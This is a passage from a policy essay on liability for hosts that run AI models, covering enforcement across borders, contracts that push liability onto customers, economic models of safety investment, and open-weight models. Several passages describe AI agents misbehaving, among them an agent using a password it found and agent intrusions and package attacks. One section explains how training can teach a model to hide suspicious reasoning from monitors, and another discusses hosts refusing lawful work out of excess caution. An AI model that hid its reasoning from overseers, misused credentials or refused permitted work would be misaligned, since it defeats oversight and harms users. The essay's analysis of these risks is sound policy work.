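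Countries can also agree to accept each other's inspections. Under the EU's AI Act, testing bodies in a non-EU country can certify high-risk AI systems if the EU has an agreement with that country. A similar agreement on monitoring would let a host prove once that it meets the standard and then sell in every country in the agreement. The host's home government would have to do the inspections, since it can examine the host's staff and machines directly. That government may want to protect its own companies, so the other governments would need a way to check its inspections.

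Governments are starting to set up channels for telling one another about AI incidents. In September 2026, the United States announced one with China. A similar channel could have brought OpenAI's warning about the Medicare break-in to Australia's leaders sooner, but it wouldn't have helped while OpenAI knew about the intrusion and hadn't reported it, because governments can pass on only what hosts tell them.

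It could be more useful if it let a victim's government ask for evidence. Under the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which includes the United States and Australia but not China, member countries keep contact points open at all hours and can ask one another to preserve computer data. A similar arrangement with China would help the hacked supplier in Ohio, because the host's logs may be gone long before the court papers arrive.

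Governments can impose sanctions when a host knowingly serves criminals. In February 2025, the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian company that had rented servers to the ransomware gang LockBit. The duty to comply falls on banks, suppliers and customers in those countries, which may no longer deal with the company. Sanctions can lag behind a company that moves its operations. After the United States sanctioned another Russian hosting company, Aeza Group, in July 2025, Aeza moved some of its operations to a British front company, which the United States sanctioned in November. A merely careless host is a much less likely target, because governments generally reserve such sanctions for firms that support crime or threaten national security.

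### When the user is also the host

Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own machine needs almost none of these firms. The table compares that person with two commercial hosts.

| Measure | Who has to act | Large foreign host | Small host on rented chips | Private user with their own machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim against a local firm | Representative, importer or reseller | Works if there is one | Rarely works | Doesn't apply |
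| App-store removal | Apple or Google | Stops new downloads | Little effect without an app | No effect |
| Network blocking | Internet providers | Stops casual users | Works until it changes address | No effect |
| Payment cut-off | Banks and card companies | Strong | Weak if it takes cryptocurrency | No effect |
| Identity checks | Hardware owner | Works if it rents chips | Strong in a cooperating country | No effect |
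| Remote-access controls | Chip sellers and data centres | Depends on its nationality and size | Usually below the threshold | No effect |

The user has no customers to lose and no service for anyone to block. Hugging Face could remove the model, but that wouldn't delete the copies people already have. Nobody else sees the prompts or the chain of thought, and the user can switch off any monitor that came with the model.

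Cost still limits which models a private user can run. A server with eight H200 chips costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so most people who want to run the largest models have to rent hardware from an owner who can check their identity. But smaller models run on an ordinary desktop computer, and developers keep making them more capable.

Ordinary law still applies to the user. If he lives in Ohio, the police can arrest him and the supplier can sue him, provided someone traces the attack to his address. If he lives in a country that won't cooperate, the supplier's best protection is its own security. The only company that could have stopped him from getting the model is its developer, which decided to publish the weights before he had done anything wrong.

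## How host liability affects safety

To stop a purchasing agent from using a password it has found, the host can spot and block the command, or the developer can train a model that wouldn't try it. Host liability gives hosts a direct reason to block such commands, but it improves the models' behavior only if a host retrains its model, switches to a better one or gets the developer to improve it.

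An independent host of Kimi can do some retraining but depends on Moonshot for deeper changes. Williams and colleagues report that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. But they also cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data weakened a model's safety training. A host that trained Kimi to leave passwords alone could therefore make it worse at refusing other things.

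### How a host's costs can reach the developer

Suppose ten hosts license a closed model, and a safer version would prevent a total of $10 million of harm a month. If the hosts pay for 24% of the harm they cause, as in the earlier example, the safer version saves them $2.4 million a month, so they would pay up to that much more for it. If bargaining splits the gain equally, the developer earns an extra $1.2 million a month. It will build the safer version only if doing so costs less than that, although preventing the harm is worth $10 million a month to society.

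*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* formalizes this argument. A provider sells access to its AI model to several competing firms, which bear the cost of accidents. The provider owes nothing for accidents but still invests in safety, because it can charge more for a safer model. It may invest too little, since it gets only part of the gain. The firms would together be willing to pay for more safety, but they don't arrange this because each negotiates its own fee.

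In the paper's model, adding liability for the provider doesn't always help. The provider and the firms invest more if better training can prevent most of the accidents, but less if most would happen even with a perfectly trained AI model, because the extra liability then mainly makes the business less profitable. The paper covers everyday errors such as bad advice, not catastrophes.

This mechanism also requires the developer to charge the host, because a host that downloads Kimi for free has no fee to renegotiate. The paper finds that total safety investment is generally lower when firms build on an open-weight model, because they lose a provider's investment that would benefit all of them at once. Moonshot may still want a safer model for its own paying customers, but other hosts' liability doesn't create that incentive.

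A contract could link the host's liability to the developer more directly. The developer could give a warranty, promising that the model meets a stated standard, or an indemnity, promising to pay claims that other people bring against the host. If Anthropic indemnified AWS for damage done by Claude, Anthropic would have to pay the damages awarded against AWS, and Anthropic is able to change how Claude is trained. A host as large as AWS might be able to negotiate such a promise, but a three-person company probably couldn't.

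### How contracts move the cost to customers

Standard contracts mostly shift liability from AI providers to their customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" if its AI makes a mistake. OpenAI's older *Business Terms* already made customers "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs", and a 2025 copy of its later *Services Agreement* has the same phrase. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to such contracts, dates an updated version of that agreement to December 2025, effective January 1, 2026.

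Anthropic makes users responsible for what they submit and for all "Actions", which include steps that Claude takes at their direction. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a customer who buys through another company's cloud platform accepts that Anthropic isn't responsible for that platform. AWS tells its customers that they are responsible for what its Bedrock service generates, so a business that uses Claude on Bedrock may find that neither company has agreed to pay for an agent's mistakes.

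Suppose the host of Kimi copied the older OpenAI terms, and the retailer had paid the host $3,000 over the past year. If the hacked supplier sued the host and won $200,000, the host could make the retailer pay the full amount, because the terms require customers to cover other people's claims related to the applications they build. If the supplier sued the retailer instead, the retailer could usually recover no more than $3,000 from the host, because the terms cap liability at twelve months' fees. The cap has exceptions, including gross negligence. OpenAI promised to cover some claims against its customers, but only intellectual property claims.

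The supplier can still sue the host because it never signed the contract that requires the retailer to reimburse the host. But if the retailer can afford to do so, the host loses little by failing to monitor. The host's remaining risk comes from customers who can't reimburse it, so it has the most reason to monitor the poorest ones.

The retailer, which now bears the risk, has a reason to choose a careful host and to limit what its agent can log in to. But it can't easily see how well a host monitors, and a small customer has to accept the host's standard terms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a similar mismatch inside companies that use agents, where the person who approves an agent's last step is exposed to liability but the designer of the memory system that caused the error is not. To make host liability change hosts' behaviour, a legislature could bar hosts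 from passing on to customers the damages caused by their own failure to monitor.

### When rules for hosts let developers do less

Even if the host does bear the cost, the developer may respond by doing less. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The developer first brings the system to a safety level s₀, and the specialist then raises it to s₁. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two firms have agreed beforehand how to share the revenue. In the simplest version, their profits are

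developer's profit = δ × r × s₁ − c₀ × s₀²

specialist's profit = (1 − δ) × r × s₁ − c₁ × (s₁ − s₀)²

Here δ is the developer's share of the revenue, r is what customers pay for each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of improving safety. Because this cost rises with the square of the improvement, each additional unit of improvement costs more than the last.

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the firms split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 and each firm earns 0.1875. If a regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49, the developer can stop investing, because the specialist will make the entire investment and still earn a profit of about 0.005. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the product ends up slightly less safe than it was without the rule.

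Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor will backfire in this way whenever both firms get a share of the revenue and costs have this form. Such a floor has to be below the level the firms would have reached without it, since the specialist must meet it. The range of floors that backfire widens as the developer's share grows and narrows as customers pay more for performance relative to safety. In a simulation with one developer and three specialists, regulating only the specialists reduced safety in two of the three markets and in total.

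The proposed remedy is to regulate both firms with enforceable rules, so that each can rely on the other. In the same example, a floor of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist doubles the product's safety and raises each firm's profit to 0.25. The firms couldn't reach this result through an informal promise, because once the developer had invested, the specialist would gain by doing less than it had agreed.

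In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares the idea to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but puts no duties on their suppliers, who may then relax their own checks. He adds that the model, since published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, doesn't measure the effect of any existing law or show whether liability works better than audits or taxes.

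The model's safety floor most resembles a negligence rule or a safe harbour, under which a host that meets a set standard owes no damages. Strict liability fits the model less well because it sets no minimum standard for the host to meet. A low standard for hosts, with no duties for developers, would be the riskiest combination.

In the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, a weak floor for the downstream firms changes nothing, and a higher one never reduces anyone's investment. The paper attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of negotiations probably matters too. In Laufer's model, the firms agree on their shares before the developer invests, so the developer can cut its spending without losing its share. In the *Market Incentives* model, they negotiate afterwards, and a developer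 that has skimped gets a lower fee because its customers must spend more to make the product safe.

The danger is therefore greater when a host commits in advance to share revenue from a developer's future models than when it can test a finished model and negotiate the price. Neither paper tests its theoretical model on real contracts. Williams and colleagues propose a similar remedy without a formal model. They recommend that rules require developers to reduce the risks from later modifications, and that governments add duties for downstream firms that can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

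### Training models to look innocent

A company that expects a court to read its model's reasoning has an incentive to make that reasoning look good. Penalising suspicious reasoning during training can teach a model to leave it out while behaving no better, which makes the reasoning less useful to a monitor.

Developers can avoid much of this problem by hiding the chain of thought from graders, the programs or people that score a model's work during training. If a grader sees only the answer and the actions, the model gets no direct reward for making its reasoning look good. A separate monitor can still read the reasoning and report anything worrying to staff, as long as its findings don't directly affect the score.

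Liability could strengthen or weaken the practice of separating graders from a model's reasoning. Under the LessWrong proposal, liability can depend on whether the model had intent. If courts looked for that intent in the model's written reasoning, a developer would have a reason to abandon the practice. A court could reduce that incentive by giving more weight to what the agent did and by treating the separation as part of reasonable care. An inspector could check a developer's training code for the separation, but an independent host of Kimi would have to rely on Moonshot's assurance.

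Hosts could create pressure to hide misbehaviour even if they don't train models themselves. If they all chose the model that set off the fewest alerts, developers would compete to reduce alerts, and might find it easier to hide evidence of misbehaviour than to prevent it. To avoid this, hosts would need tests in which they already know whether the model misbehaved, so that a model doesn't score better just because its reasoning reveals less.

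### Refusals, privacy and disclosure

A host can also reduce its risk by refusing work. One commenter on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* predicted that the rule would lead to the "cover-your-ass" caution found in many other fields. The author replied that it might let companies permit more. A company would have to refuse only answers that could make a human adviser criminally liable, rather than all biological research, which the author says Claude refuses.

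That reply is reasonable for a rule that applies only when the model does something wrong. Under strict liability for any harm, the host would pay even where a human adviser would not be at fault, so it would have reason to refuse more requests. Independent researchers would probably suffer most, because their work can look dangerous and they pay little compared with large customers. A regulator could check for excessive caution by sending hosts a set of lawful requests and publishing how many they refuse.

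More monitoring also means that hosts read more private material. OpenAI's older contract allowed it to use business customers' content to provide the service, obey the law and enforce its policies. The later agreement also allows it to use that content to prevent abuse. Liability may have had nothing to do with this change, but the change shows how easily a host can widen its own permission to use customers' content. Roll Call reports that at the Senate hearing in September, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI evaluation group Apollo Research recommended preserving agents' chains of thought. That would help investigators, but it could also preserve private material, because an agent that sorts medical records may repeat parts of them in its reasoning.

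A customer that objects to this can run a model on its own machines. It then becomes the host, so it has to decide whether the privacy is worth taking on the liability.

The effect on disclosure could be more serious. OpenAI has notified "dozens of third parties" about its agents' conduct, according to Dickinson Wright, and its public admissions gave claimants useful evidence. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that Hugging Face hadn't sued over its clean-up costs because technically sophisticated firms prefer to cooperate after a breach, so that others will share information with them. If host liability made such lawsuits routine, hosts might disclose less.

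A host that stays silent about an attack by its agents also risks being found out, because the agents may leave traces. In May 2026, an attack involving hundreds of packages forced RubyGems, a registry of software packages, to pause sign-ups. Dickinson Wright reports that independent researchers later linked the attack to a swarm of OpenAI agents, partly because some package names contained "oai". OpenAI says it is investigating. A single login with a valid password leaves much less to find, so victims of such intrusions depend more on the host to tell them. Disclosure also has some legal value, since OpenAI cites its technical report in its defence.

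### Small hosts and shell companies

Some monitoring costs are the same for a small host as for a large one. Suppose it costs $100,000 a month to keep staff on call at all hours. A host with 10 million sessions a day pays about a thirtieth of a cent per session, while one with 10,000 sessions a day pays 33 cents. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that once companies have to pay for their agents' failures, success will depend on having enough capital to absorb losses and good enough data to check agents' work cheaply. Both would favour large companies.

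Some small hosts might therefore close. That would be an improvement if they couldn't have paid for the harm they caused, but it would also reduce competition. Customers would then pay more and have fewer alternatives when a large host refused lawful work.

Liability could also have the opposite effect and create more small hosts. Commenters on the LessWrong post pointed out that a person could set up a limited liability company just to run a model, and that large firms could use shell companies to absorb damages. A host might serve its riskiest customers through a subsidiary with almost no assets. Compulsory insurance would make this less attractive because the subsidiary would need cover before it could operate. However, insurance would also raise the cost of entry for honest small hosts.

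### Whether customers would move abroad

The main political objection to strict rules is that they would help China. At the September hearing, Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to compete with China on AI, a position Roll Call describes as closer to President Trump's than Josh Hawley's call for liability is. The objection holds for host liability only if the extra cost would move many customers to Chinese hosts.

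Lower prices already gave customers a reason to consider Chinese models before anyone proposed these bills. In November 2025, Moonshot charged $0.60 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens for Kimi K2 Thinking, while Anthropic charged $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.5. An agent session with 200,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens would have cost about $0.17 with Kimi and $1.50 with Claude. If monitoring added five cents to each session, the price would rise by 3% for Claude and by almost 30% for Kimi. Monitoring would have little effect on the choice between Claude and Kimi, but it could greatly affect the choice between a monitored host of Kimi and an unmonitored one.

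Differences in capability limit how far customers will switch. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. That gap matters to a company that needs the strongest model for difficult programming, but much less to a retailer whose purchasing agent compares prices.

*State of AI* (2025), by Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, studied traffic on OpenRouter, which passes requests to many different hosts. Chinese open-weight models handled about 13% of the tokens on average over the year to late 2025, and nearly 30% in some weeks. OpenRouter's users are largely developers who shop around, so the share in the wider market may be lower. The study also classifies models by developer rather than host, so an American company that hosts Kimi in Ohio adds to the Chinese share even though an American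 court can reach it. The prices and shares in this section are about a year old, so they give only a rough idea of the pressure on customers now.

Fear of losing access may also push customers towards open-weight models. Fast Company Middle East reports that Anthropic withdrew two models from everyone after the US government's June restrictions on foreign nationals, because it couldn't verify users' nationality in real time. A few weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3 and then published its weights. A business that downloads those weights can keep running the model even if Moonshot withdraws it.

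The opposing argument is that businesses want a host they can hold responsible. The LessWrong post asks whether a company would rather run Kimi and take the risk itself, or pay for Claude and let Anthropic take the risk. The "solely responsible" clauses weaken this argument considerably. A customer that must cover claims about its own application, and can recover only a year's fees, passes little risk to an American host.

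Hosts could make the argument true by offering better terms. OpenAI's promise to cover intellectual property claims against its customers suggests that customers value protection and that a large host will sometimes provide it. A similar promise to cover damage done by agents would give American hosts an advantage over foreign hosts, whose promises are harder to enforce. It would also give American hosts a strong reason to monitor the agents.

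The table shows what would change if an American business moved its agent.

| Where the agent's model runs | Who can monitor it | Whom an American victim can realistically sue | Who can change the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| American developer's own service | The developer | The developer and the customer | The developer |
| American host of Kimi | The host | The host and the customer | Moonshot; the host by fine-tuning |
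| Chinese host of Kimi | The Chinese host | Mainly the customer | Moonshot; the host by fine-tuning |
| The customer's own machines | The customer | The customer | Moonshot; the customer by fine-tuning |

An American customer that moves to a foreign host can still be taken to court. A bank or a large retailer therefore gains little legal protection by moving, and it may lose a host that could have paid part of any damages. Relocation is more damaging when the customer is also hard to find or has no money.

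Suppose domestic hosts already monitor a little, so their models cause $6 million of harm a month instead of $10 million. Liability leads them to monitor better, which reduces the harm to $4 million. If customers who account for a third of the harm then moved to hosts that don't monitor, the total would return to $6 million. These customers might be far fewer than a third of all customers, because people who want to break the law have the strongest reason to avoid monitoring. But some of them will have moved before liability is introduced, so fewer will be left to move because of it.

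### Whether deployer liability favours open weights

Another dispute under the LessWrong post was about open-weight models. One commenter thought that making only the deployer liable would give developers an enormous incentive to publish weights, especially for the riskiest models. The author replied that it might do the opposite, since companies choosing which model to run would avoid one for which they alone would be liable.

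Holding only deployers liable would give developers the most reason to publish the weights of the models that do the most damage. Suppose a developer can earn $50 million a year by hosting a new model. If it expects to pay $10 million in damages, it makes $40 million and has good reason to keep the weights private. If it expects to pay $80 million, it would lose $30 million by hosting. It could cancel the release, but it could also publish the weights, owe nothing for what others do with them, and perhaps gain attention or customers for its other services.

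A responsible host considering the same $80 million would decline to run the model. Liability does reduce demand from hosts that expect to pay, but it would leave those that don't, because they are poor, hidden or abroad. So the rule could reduce ordinary commercial use of a risky open-weight model while making it more available to the people most likely to misuse it.

Host liability won't make most leading American developers publish their best models, because they earn too much from hosting them. I'm more concerned about developers that already publish weights for other reasons, since host liability gives them no reason to stop. Keeping developers partly liable for foreseeable harm would help, as would the strict liability for developers that Paul Ohm recommended to the Senate. Neither would do much about a developer abroad whose assets a court can't reach.

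A commenter suggested that a court could instead ban everyone from running a model that had committed a serious crime, and closely related models, until its maker had shown that a retrained version was safe. This would put direct pressure on makers to train safer models, and it would cover both open and closed models. Another commenter objected that a business could lose its product overnight because a stranger's odd prompt had made the underlying model misbehave. The ban would also bind only hosts that obey the court, so a foreign host could keep serving the model to customers whom American hosts had to turn away.
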